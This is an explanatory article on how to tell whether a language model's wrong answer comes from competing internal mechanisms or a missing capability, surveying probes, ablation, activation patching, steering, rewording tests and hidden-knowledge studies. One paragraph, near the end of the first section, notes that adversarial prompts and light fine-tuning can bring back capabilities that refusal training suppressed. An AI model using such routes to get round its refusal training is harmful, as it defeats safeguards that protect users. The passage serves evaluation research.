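# How to tell whether a language model's error comes from competing mechanisms or a missing capability

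## What the two diagnoses mean and what each predicts

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of writing and don't program its abilities by hand. People mostly find out what a model can do by asking it questions and grading the answers. But a wrong answer can have different causes, and the grade is the same for all of them.

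*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of models whose parameters anyone can download. One completion of the prompt "An animal that cannot fly is a" was "bird", which is wrong except for flightless birds such as ostriches. The model may be missing a capability. In that case, no part of the network combines "cannot" and "fly" in a useful way, so "fly" brings up "bird" and the negation has no meaningful effect. Or the model may have competing mechanisms, where one part of the network combines the two words and raises the score of answers like "dog", but another part responds only to the association between flying and birds and raises the score of "bird" by more.

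A *pathway* here means a set of model components whose combined output pushes towards a particular answer. In *pathway competition*, one pathway supports the right answer, but another pathway that is stronger on that input supports a wrong one. In an *absent capability*, no pathway computes or retrieves the right answer for that kind of input. Some errors have other causes, such as a test format that the model cannot follow, but people most often confuse these two.

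Recent models still make mistakes with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one 37 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the model.

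### The parts of a transformer that the tests use

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and feed-forward neurons, which process the information at a single position. Each of these components reads the vector and adds to it instead of overwriting it. The running vector at each position is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The attention heads within a layer work in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream.

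The model converts the final vector at the last position into one raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum of component outputs and its conversion to logits is linear apart from a rescaling step, each component adds some amount to the logit for "dog" and some amount to the logit for "bird". The token with the higher total gets the higher probability.

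The *margin* is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the highest-scoring wrong answer. If the model picks its top-scoring token, a negative margin means an error. A margin of −1.5 makes the wrong answer about 4.5 times (e^1.5) as probable as the right one, while a margin of −10 makes it about 22,000 times as probable.

Researchers have four main ways of getting at what happens in between.

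A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations, for instance whether the prompt contained a negation. A successful probe shows that those activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

*Ablation* means switching off or neutralising a component to see how the model's output changes. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero. If ablating a component raises the margin, that component was pushing the model away from the right answer.

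In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in a controlled way, such as "can fly" and "cannot fly", and copies internal activations from one run into the other. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) uses a version that copies one layer at a time and counts a layer as causally important if its activations from the good run restore the good run's output.

*Steering* changes activations during a run by adding a vector or rescaling components. The vector usually comes from the average difference between activations under two contrasting conditions. For example, Yoon and colleagues computed the average change that a negation makes to activations at the last prompt token, then subtracted it at that token. At the most effective layer, this restored the un-negated answer in up to 48.6 percent of cases.

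### The same wrong answer from two different sums

Suppose only three components affect the choice between "dog" and "bird". One responds to "animal", one to "cannot", and one to "fly". The numbers below are invented.

| Component | Competing pathways: "dog" | Competing pathways: "bird" | Absent capability: "dog" | Absent capability: "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to "animal" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
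| Responds to "cannot" | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Responds to "fly" | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Total logit | 5.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Margin | −1.5 | | −1.5 | |

The totals are identical, so nobody could tell these two models apart from this one output, even with the exact logits. In the model with competing pathways, the "cannot" component favours "dog" by 2.5, but the "fly" component outweighs it by favouring "bird" by 4.0. In the other model, the "cannot" component reacts to the prompt but favours neither answer.

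Switching off the "fly" component leaves "dog" ahead by 5.0 to 2.5 if the pathways compete, but leaves the two options tied at 5.0 if the capability is absent. On a two-option test, a tie amounts to a random guess, which is right half the time. A model that was always wrong would therefore seem to improve to 50 percent, even though it has no correct computation to uncover.

Alternatively, we can double the output of the "cannot" component and leave the "fly" component unchanged. This raises the margin from −1.5 to +1.0 in the model with competing pathways, but the margin stays at −1.5 in the other model because its "cannot" component has zero output.

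In real models, support for an answer can be spread across several components. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mostly in the model Pythia-2.8b. Some attention heads promote things connected with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome, while others promote countries in general. "Italy" ranks first because both groups promote it, although most of the individual mechanisms could not do the task alone. So a researcher who inspects components one at a time and finds none that ranks the right answer first has not yet shown that the capability is absent.

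A mechanism can also support an answer by lowering the rival's logit, which changes the margin as much as raising the answer's own logit by the same amount. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), where the phrase comes from, tested the small model GPT-2 on prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". It used only facts that the model completed correctly without the redefinition. This established beforehand that the model had the factual answer, which is usually the hardest part of the diagnosis. The redefined answer still beat the factual one in 96 percent of 10,000 prompts. Measuring what each component added to the two logits showed that the factual information acted mainly by lowering "Google", not by raising "Apple". Whether "Google" is an error depends on how one reads the word "redefine".

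The sum is also a simplification, because contributions measured one at a time need not add up. Later components take the output of earlier ones as input, so removing one can change the output of others, and the rescaling step depends on the whole vector. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) reports that in 171 of 185 runs on three models, patching two sites together made their predicted interaction over ten times more visible than patching one site at a time.

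### What it takes to have a capability

To say that a model lacks a capability, we need some idea of what having it would mean. The usual starting point is Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between *competence*, a speaker's idealised knowledge of a grammar, and *performance*, the use of that knowledge in actual speech. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) restates the distinction without relying on a notion of knowledge made for humans. It defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

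A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a nervous student who understands the material may fail. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily accept that language models can perform well without competence, but mostly forget that they can also fail despite having it. One cause they list for the second kind of case is "mechanistic interference", their term for pathway competition, in which a network has learned a mechanism for solving a problem but another process disrupts it. Their example is a small transformer learning modular addition (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock). It forms a general method, but memorised answers from its training data keep interfering with its results on new sums until later training removes them.

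All this shows that a model can fail despite having the capability, but not that it has the capability. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats this as an inference to the best explanation. We can still attribute the capability to a model that fails if another plausible account explains the failure better than a missing capability does. Attributing the capability therefore requires such an account, and competing pathways are one candidate.

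Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* gives a more exact definition. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". More precisely, a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions and reliably across a range of questions, its output succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that the model aims at the task. The definition counts only the architecture and parameters as the model, so the wording of the prompt and the procedure for choosing a token from the probabilities are among the background conditions.

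Trying matters because a model can give the right answer by coincidence. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who instructs a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly outputs 57 without adding the numbers. To rule out such cases, they propose a behavioural test in which the output should change when something relevant changes (24 in place of 23) and stay the same when something irrelevant does ("plus" in place of the plus sign).

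Suppose a model that makes the "bird" error also completes "An animal that can fly is a" with "bird". Its output doesn't change with the negation, so it does not count as an attempt at the negated question, and the test excludes the item instead of scoring it as a failure. This would happen whether the model had competing pathways or no relevant pathway at all. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions where few attempts remain, and suggest that in such cases the criteria for success might apply to a model's internal states. For diagnosing errors, it therefore helps to include the internal cause in the definition: a *capability* is a computation or stored fact that lets a model produce the right answer over a stated range of inputs, under stated conditions.

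It is harder to show that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. To show that it has the capability, a researcher needs to find only one set of conditions under which it succeeds. To show that it lacks the capability, the researcher would have to rule out every such set, and nobody can try them all. A researcher can therefore defend a claim of absence only for a specified range of inputs and set of permitted aids.

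Whether a model counts as lacking a capability depends on which aids it is allowed. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, Huginn-0125, that can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before it answers. Given a sentence about glow sticks in mason jars, ending with "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big", it favours "jars" after a few rounds and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more, with no change to its parameters. It is less clear whether to allow fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples. Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a new model, but they accept that if very little training brings out an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original had it. A prompt that gives the model the answer to repeat is never admissible.

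A diagnosis also needs to specify the range of inputs it covers and what its score means. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, points out that an average score and an estimate of mastery over specified skills measure different things and are not directly comparable. If a model handles "not in Asia" but fails on "cannot fly", whether it lacks "negation" depends on what the evaluator meant by the word. A usable verdict includes the conditions, for example that no pathway computes the right answer on prompts of this form, with a one-token answer, no worked examples and unchanged parameters.

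### What each diagnosis predicts

With the conditions fixed, the two diagnoses lead to different expectations.

| Test | Pathway competition | Absent capability |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question without giving away the answer | Some wordings bring out the right answer, by strengthening its support or weakening the rival | Right answers appear no more often than chance would produce |
| Probing the activations | A probe can read the right answer on items outside its own training set | A probe finds the ingredients of the question at most, not the answer |
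| Removing the rival | The right answer takes the lead | Another wrong answer takes the lead, or the top candidates come out roughly level |
| Adding support | Amplifying the model's own weak signal can turn the answer round | Amplification does not help; only information from outside does |

The entry on ingredients matters because a model can represent "not" and "fly" without any component that combines them. A probe can then correctly detect the negation even though the model lacks the capability. The last row is the riskiest to rely on, because if a researcher derives the added support from the right answer itself, even a model with no relevant pathway will produce that answer.

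The competition diagnosis also predicts that errors will be more common on items where the rival mechanism is strong. Yoon and colleagues found something like this, since models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident of it. This is weak evidence on its own, because any change to the input, even a meaningless one, will change a weakly preferred answer more easily than a strongly preferred one.

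Many of the predictions in the right-hand column are null results, which can also come from a badly placed intervention or a poorly trained probe. Evidence that a capability is missing therefore accumulates slowly.

### Why the label matters

The two diagnoses call for different repairs. If the capability is absent, the model needs training data that contain the fact or exercise the skill, or a document or tool that supplies the missing piece when the question comes up. The best-known candidate for such a gap is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to produce A when asked about B. If pathways compete, the model already has what it needs, and a change of prompt, an adjustment while it runs or a modest amount of further training may be enough.

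Yoon and colleagues based a training method on the competition diagnosis. The method takes the change in logits that a negation already causes in the model, multiplies it until another answer leads the original one by a set amount, and trains the model towards the resulting logits. It therefore assumes that the negation already shifts the logits in a useful direction. With this training, the share of negated questions on which Gemma 3-12B-IT changed its answer rose from 58.1 to 96.6 percent on the benchmark that supplied the training data, and from 46.9 to 85.0 percent on five others.

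Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers reached almost the same figure on the training benchmark, 96.8 percent. But after fine-tuning, a single stock answer made up about 92 percent of responses to each type of question on average, compared with about 13 percent for the method that amplifies the model's own signal. A score based only on whether answers changed would miss this difference.

The diagnosis also affects estimates of what a model could do for other users. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model on human preferences, the usual way of making it refuse harmful requests, leaves most of its underlying capabilities intact and mainly changes how often it uses them. Adversarial prompts and light fine-tuning can bring the behaviour back. An evaluator who records such a capability as absent will underestimate what a user can get the model to do with a different prompt. Treating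 every failure as a hidden ability is the opposite mistake, because then no test result could show that a model lacks a capability.

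## Asking the same thing in other ways

The easiest tests only require sending a model questions and reading its answers, so they also work on commercial models whose parameters are secret. An evaluator can repeat a question, reword it, ask separately for the facts it depends on, or change who seems to have made the mistake. A right answer to any of these variants is some evidence that the model has the capability. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on whether the model could have reached the answer by luck or with help.

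### Repeating the question

The evaluator first has to settle on the question and decide which answers to accept. If the list of accepted answers is too short, the evaluator will mistake right answers in an unexpected form for ignorance. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) accepted only exact matches with a reference answer. When they read 40 of the answers this rule had marked wrong, they found one that was essentially right.

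A single answer also depends partly on chance, because models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. The model divides its logits by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. *Greedy* decoding always picks the most likely token.

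Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, repeated questions to separate ignorance from errors that a model makes despite having the answer. Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5, with three worked examples in the prompt. If all six answers were wrong, the researchers attributed the failure to ignorance. If all six were right, they counted the answer as known. They set aside the remaining questions, which made up only 3 to 5 percent of the total when *HACK* used the same procedure. About two thirds of the TriviaQA answers and one third of the Natural Questions answers counted as known.

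The middle group is small partly because the sampling temperature is low, which makes the split look cleaner than it is. In the invented model from the previous section, competing pathways leave "dog" 1.5 logits behind "bird", so greedy decoding always gives "bird". A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap to 3, and if these are the only two candidates, "dog" comes up in about 5 percent of draws. The chance that it never comes up in five draws is 0.953^5, or 78 percent, so the procedure would usually classify this model as ignorant even though it has a pathway for the right answer. At a temperature of 1, that chance falls to 37 percent.

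It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Simhi and colleagues varied the temperature (up to 1.5), the number and length of the answers, and the worked examples. On average, the labels from any two set-ups agreed about 93 percent of the time, but agreement fell to about 80 percent when they left out the worked examples. So near misses are probably a minority, but "never right" still means only that the model did not give the answer in this format.

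An "always right" result is better evidence, but six correct answers are weaker evidence than they seem. At a low temperature, most samples repeat the greedy answer, so a model that guesses right once may guess right six times. This matters most for questions with few plausible answers, such as which ocean contains the Java Trench.

### Wrong answers to known questions

Simhi and colleagues then asked the known questions again with altered prompts. Some prompts included an instruction to be accurate. Others were written in the voice of a character, such as an anxious student or a grandmother. A third kind contained typos and described a weak student called Bob who needed only a bare pass on a hard test. The harshest prompts placed three other questions, each with a wrong answer, before the real question. The table gives the range across the three models and two collections, and its last two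 columns show how many errors a simple instruction corrected.

| Altered prompt | Known questions answered wrongly | Errors despite knowledge repaired | Errors from ignorance repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for accuracy | 4–12% | 17–34% | 2% |
| Character's voice | 4–13% | 21–35% | 2–3% |
| Bob's test | 4–14% | 17–28% | 1–2% |
| Wrong answers first | 11–24% | 9–51% | 1–3% |

For example, Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the original prompt, but the Arctic fox when told to be accurate. Mistral-7B changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. In *HACK*, ordinary-looking prompts also produced errors on 4 to 11 percent of the questions whose answers the model knew. Even among questions that two models both knew, they mostly failed on different ones. This suggests that the errors depend on the model and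 prompt together, not just on some questions being hard.

A model's confidence does not identify these errors either. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes cases where a model passes the knowledge test but gives a wrong answer with high certainty under another prompt.

The repair instruction, placed before the altered prompt, asked for factual and precise answers regardless of any problems in the text. It corrected far more of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer than of those it made from ignorance. Simhi and colleagues attribute the few repairs in the ignorance group to wrong labels. This is plausible because the scoring check in *HACK* found one mistake in 40, or 2.5 percent, which is close to the repair rate in that group.

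### How much of the contrast comes from the selection

The contrast comes partly from how the groups were defined. A question entered the "despite knowledge" group only if the model answered it correctly six times under one prompt and incorrectly under another. Since changing the prompt had already changed the answers to these questions, one would expect another change to correct some of them. The ignorance group contains only questions the model had already failed six times. Almost any change to the prompt would probably work better on the first group, whether or not it mentioned being factual.

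The accuracy prompts were paraphrases of "Generate answers that are entirely factual and precise", which is also the first half of the repair instruction. So nearly the same sentence counts as a source of errors in one step and as a fix in the next. The altered prompts also used different worked examples than the knowledge test did (one instead of three in the milder settings), so the added text may not have caused all of the errors.

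The repair rate also depends on how the instruction is worded. With a slightly different instruction, Mistral's repair rate after wrong answers fell from about 50 percent to between 16 and 18 percent. The ignorance group still did much worse, so the ordering of the groups is more reliable than the exact rates. A better design would include a control instruction of the same length with irrelevant content, and would measure repair with wordings not used to sort the questions.

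However, selection can't explain everything. At least half of the errors survived the instruction in nearly every setting, whereas most should have disappeared when the prompt changed again if they were independent accidents on questions the model normally gets right. Something in the altered prompt kept producing the wrong answer. A rival pathway could explain this, but so could a prompt that fails to trigger retrieval.

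*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the better design. Kim and colleagues sorted errors by whether any rewording recovered the right answer, then tested existing repair methods that were given only the original question. Seven uncertainty-based methods repaired an average of 29.5 percent of the recoverable errors and 3.9 percent of the others. They argue that the categories therefore predict which interventions work and don't just restate their definition. That argument is fair, but it doesn't establish two separate kinds of error. A question that the model answers correctly under some rewording may just have a small negative margin, which is easier for any method to overcome.

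### Rewording and lucky guesses

To sort the errors, Kim and colleagues took questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked each in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and decoding settings. With ten paraphrases, 62 percent of the errors were recoverable, meaning the model answered correctly at least once. In 36 percent, the model was never right and never expressed uncertainty, and in the other 2 percent it expressed uncertainty at least once but was never right. Ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as 30.

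When one of the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know", the group that was always wrong and never uncertain shrank from 36 to 4 percent, and the uncertain group grew to 32 percent. So for most errors that no rewording fixed, the model expressed doubt at least once when allowed to. This fits missing knowledge better than a competing mechanism that confidently produces the wrong answer, although two mechanisms of similar strength could also produce doubt.

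Adding paraphrases can turn a "never right" question into a recoverable one, but not the reverse. Kim and colleagues conclude that the "never right" share is an upper bound on the knowledge the model can't reach. But this assumes that no right answer was a guess. If a model that doesn't know the answer guesses right with probability p on each of n independent attempts, it will be right at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

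| Chance of a right guess per attempt | At least one right in 10 | At least one right in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 4 | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 20 | 40% | 79% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 3% |

For a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question, one right answer among ten rewordings is worthless as evidence that the model knows the answer. It is better evidence if the answer is hard to guess, such as an exact date or an obscure surname. A model also tends to repeat the same guess across rewordings, which makes an accidental success less likely than it would be if the attempts were independent. But an evaluator who keeps rewording the question until the model gets it right will almost always conclude that the model had hidden knowledge, even when it was guessing.

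It helps to count the correct answers, not just record whether there was one. In Kim and colleagues' data, Gemma answered the median recoverable question correctly in 17 percent of paraphrases and Llama in 13 percent, or about five and four out of 30. A model guessing with a 1 in 20 chance of being right would get five or more right out of 30 only 1.6 percent of the time, but with a 1 in 10 chance this rises to 18 percent. Guessing is therefore an unlikely explanation for many of the recoverable questions, but the models did no better than the median on half of them, and some of those correct answers could be luck.

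One way to estimate the guess rate is to score the model's answers about one person's birthplace against the birthplaces of other, similar people. If "Vienna" is right for many of them, a model needs little knowledge to answer "Vienna" correctly.

### Hints and easier questions

A paraphrase can also give the model information it lacked. To check their machine-written paraphrases for hints, Kim and colleagues compared the probability of the right answer after the original question with its probability after the paraphrases. The average difference was close to zero for both recoverable and unrecoverable errors, so the paraphrases probably didn't give answers away in general. One paraphrase out of 30 could still contain a hint, though, and a single correct answer is enough to make a question count as recoverable.

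Other changes make the task easier without stating the answer. Offering four options lets the model recognize the answer instead of recalling it, and gives a model that doesn't know the answer a 25 percent chance of guessing it. Asking for "an animal that lives on the ground" instead of "an animal that cannot fly" removes the negation, so a right answer isn't evidence that the model can process "cannot". A rewording that tests for a stored fact can ask for it in any way, but one that tests for a computation must still require the model to perform that computation.

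Harding and Sharadin check that the output changes when the question does, which helps to catch both problems. If the new wording produces "dog" both when the question asks for an animal that can fly and when it asks for one that cannot, the model is giving a default answer rather than processing the negation.

### Reaching an answer does not reveal a rival

If a rewording passes all these checks and the model answers correctly much more often than it would by chance, then the fact is in the model and some prompts can retrieve it. But this doesn't show that pathways competed on the original prompt.

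Llama's answer could have changed from "polar bear" to "Arctic fox" in two ways. The model may have retrieved "polar bear" both times, but the second prompt strengthened a general association between Greenland and Arctic animals until it outweighed the correct answer. Or the second prompt may never have triggered the retrieval, and the model fell back on a plausible Arctic animal. In the second case, no pathway supported the right answer on that input, so there was no competition. Suppressing "Arctic fox" would restore "polar bear" in the first case, but in the second it might produce another wrong answer, such as "reindeer".

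Token probabilities, where a model's interface gives them, can suggest that something in the model supports the right answer even though the prompt failed. The clue is that the right answer comes a close second on that prompt, but not on similar questions where it would be wrong. Copying activations from a successful wording into a failed one, which a later section covers, can test this more directly. The WikiProfile benchmark, discussed below with the reversal curse, addresses the related problem of distinguishing facts a model has stored from facts it can recall.

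Failure on every rewording is also ambiguous. The model may lack the capability, or a competing mechanism could be strong enough to win under every wording. If the margin is −10, rewordings that shift it by one or two points would never produce the right answer.

### Asking for the deciding facts separately

A model may have all the facts a question depends on and still answer wrongly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. One question was whether Albert Einstein or Edward Witten is the theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. In separate conversations, the model also had to say whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did.

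Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its low thinking setting chose the wrong scientist on 699 questions (24 percent). In 424 of these errors, or about 61 percent, it had answered both factual questions correctly. That share ranged from 36 to 80 percent across the eight combinations of model and thinking setting. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, Claude's errors fell from 699 to five, so it could evidently compare two scientists when given the facts.

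The 61 percent needs a correction for guessing, because the factual questions have yes-or-no answers. Of Claude's other errors, 266 came with one fact right and nine with neither. Suppose that the model tosses a fair coin whenever it doesn't know a fact. For every case in which it knew one fact and guessed the other wrongly, there should then be about one in which it guessed rightly and appeared to know both. Working this through:

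- The nine errors with neither fact right are a quarter of the cases in which it knew neither, so there were about 36 of these. They also account for 18 of the errors with one fact right and nine with both.
- The remaining 248 errors with one fact right imply another 248 in which a lucky guess completed the pair.
- This leaves 424 − 9 − 248 = 167 errors in which the model knew both facts, or 24 percent of the total.

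The coin-toss assumption is probably too harsh, since some wrong answers will be firm false beliefs rather than guesses. But the true share could be well below 61 percent. The factual questions can also undercount ignorance. In each pair, the right answer is "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, so a model that knows nothing and always says "no" gets one right. Hu and colleagues' finding that the model had both facts wrong in at most 5.5 percent of errors therefore doesn't mean that complete ignorance is that rare. Open questions, such as "Which major prizes did Einstein receive?", would leave less room for guessing.

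Even a solid result of this kind shows only that the facts were available separately. The model may have failed to retrieve them while reading the longer question, or failed to combine them without writing them out. With more thinking, Claude's error rate fell from 24 to 6 percent, which fits either explanation.

Hu and colleagues favour a version of pathway competition in which a common association overrides the deciding fact. Their results did not support the simplest candidate for that association, a preference for the more famous scientist. Claude at the low setting erred on 17 percent of questions when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, but on 34 percent otherwise. They suggest that the association is more specific, for instance between a person and an award, but describe their evidence as behavioural and not mechanistic.

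### Changing who made the mistake

The last behavioural test keeps the error the same and changes who appears to have made it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed a wrong statement, such as "The answer is 3" in reply to 1 + 1, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. If the model corrects the statement in the user's message but not in its own reply, it must have the knowledge needed for the correction.

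Fourteen open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning took the test. These are their average accuracies:

| Source of the error | In the user's message | In the model's reply | In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School maths with inserted errors | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder maths with errors by language models | 62% | 20% | 50% |

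Tsui calculates a model's *blind spot* by dividing the share of errors it fixes in its own reply by the share it fixes in the user's message, then subtracting the result from one. If a model fixes 80 percent of the user's errors and 20 percent of its own, the blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75 percent. The average blind spot was 64.5 percent. Models trained to reason at length had small or even negative blind spots, so this average does not apply to current reasoning models.

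Adding the word "Wait" removed most of the gap. The word contains no fact about arithmetic, so it is a better aid than a rewording that might carry a hint. But it does suggest that something is wrong, and half of the very simple questions ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, so a model can correct a wrong answer to these by switching to the other number. To find out whether "Wait" leads a model to check its work or just to change its answer, researchers would also have to add it after correct answers.

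The design is good at ruling out missing knowledge, but it doesn't isolate a competing mechanism. The model can respond to an error in the user's message in a new turn, but to correct an error in its own reply, it has to continue a text that may already look finished. Tsui notes that the experiment can't vary the speaker independently of the position in the conversation. The models may also have had little practice at correcting themselves, since most examples in the ordinary fine-tuning datasets Tsui examined contain no words that typically introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However".

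The model also didn't make the inserted errors itself. When Tsui presented models with their own natural errors as if they came from a user, the models corrected only 4 to 11 percent. They might have corrected some of these anyway if asked the question again, so the test needs a control that repeats the question without showing the error. For the remaining 89 to 96 percent, the model may lack the knowledge, or the same competing mechanism may produce the error again even when it is attributed to someone else.

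## Looking for the right answer inside the model

When no rewording of a question brings out the right answer, researchers can still look for it in the model's activations if the model's parameters are public. If a probe can read the right answer from the activations on questions that the model gets wrong, that is evidence for competing mechanisms rather than a missing capability.

### Training and testing a probe

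Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, probed Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, as it added three-digit numbers. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect questions and label each one with whatever the probe should read. Sun and colleagues used 800 sums such as "327+471", labelled with the first digit of the true total. They chose the sums so that the model got about half of them wrong.
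2. Run the model on every question and save its residual stream at one layer and one token position. They saved it at the equals sign, just before the model answers.
3. Set some questions aside for the test, in this case 30 percent.
4. Fit the probe on the remaining questions. One version holds a separate list of weights for each digit from 0 to 9. It multiplies each list by the activations, adds up the products and picks the digit with the highest total. Training adjusts these weights and leaves the language model unchanged.
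5. Measure how often the probe is right on the held-out questions, then repeat the procedure for other layers.

In the last few layers, the best probes read the first digit of the true total correctly more than 90 percent of the time. A probe that only read the digit the model was about to write would be right about 50 percent of the time, since the model got half of the sums wrong. Even if the best probes were right on every sum the model got right, they must also have been right on at least 80 percent of the sums the model got wrong.

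### What a successful probe has read

Sun and colleagues' probe read the right answer itself, without anyone having to supply it. This is the most direct evidence that a model that answered wrongly had computed a better answer than the one it gave. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result on trials where a model chose the wrong one of the competing values. A probe on the final layer picked the right value 74 percent of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

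A probe can also read *a preference among given candidates*. In a multiple-choice question, the candidates are already in the prompt. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to read the correct option and another to read the option the model would choose. Both probes worked, and their outputs often differed. For an open question, the researcher adds each candidate answer to the question in turn and has the probe score the resulting activations. Success shows that the model can recognise the answer, but not that it can produce it.

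Finally, a probe may detect *an error signal*, a sign that the model's own answer is wrong. This doesn't show that the model has the right answer. For example, a model's activations may mark a name as unfamiliar without containing any information about that person's birthplace. The exception is a question with only two options, where ruling out one leaves the other.

Researchers can easily confuse the error signal with the other two because "the model knows it is wrong" sounds like "the model knows the answer". *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes a probe that separates questions the model answers correctly at least once in six attempts from questions it never answers correctly. Such a probe indicates whether the model can reach the correct answer, but not what that answer is.

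Some error signals don't concern the answer. In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. They added typos to school maths problems and trained probes on the activations of the model LLaDA-8B. They evaluated the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

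A probe for typos reached an AUC of over 0.99, but when Yadav and colleagues used it to predict whether the model's answer was right, its AUC was only 0.53 (guessing gives 0.5). A probe trained on correctness reached 0.72, but a version that saw only the activations for the question, before the model answered, reached 0.65. So about two thirds of the correctness probe's advantage over guessing could come from how hard the question was for the model.

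*Physics of Language Models* (2024) used probes to find wrong intermediate states in the model before it wrote its first step. Such a probe locates a mistake, but it doesn't show that the model also has the right result.

### Ranking answers that the model never gives

The best-known study of candidate preferences is by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a method for scoring answers. Take every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question. The knowledge score K is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

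K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

Suppose the question is about Greenland's national animal and there are five candidates. These scores are invented.

| Candidate | Probability that the model generates it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic fox | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Reindeer | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Polar bear (correct) | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Musk ox | 0.10 | 0.20 |
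| Walrus | 0.05 | 0.05 |

There are four pairs, one for each wrong answer. "Polar bear" has a higher generation probability than "musk ox" and "walrus" but not the other two, so K is 2/4, or 0.5. Its probe score is higher than those of all four wrong answers, so K for the probe is 1. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has *hidden knowledge* when a score based on its internal activations gives a higher K than every score based on its output probabilities.

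In one real case, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight correct-wrong pairs. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, and generation probability ranked only three of the pairs correctly (K = 3/8). Asking the model whether each candidate was correct raised K to 5/8, and the probe ranked all eight pairs correctly. However, the probe gave even its top candidate, "Volvo Buses", only a 46.5 percent chance of being correct. It would have rejected every candidate if used as a yes-or-no classifier with the usual 50 percent cut-off, so the evidence that the model knows the answer is in the ranking.

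In the full study, Gekhman and colleagues asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and used another language model to judge which were correct. If the true answer wasn't among the samples, they added it to the candidates. The probe's K was higher than that of the best output-based score for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40 percent, enough to take K from 0.50 to 0.70, for example, and ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma.

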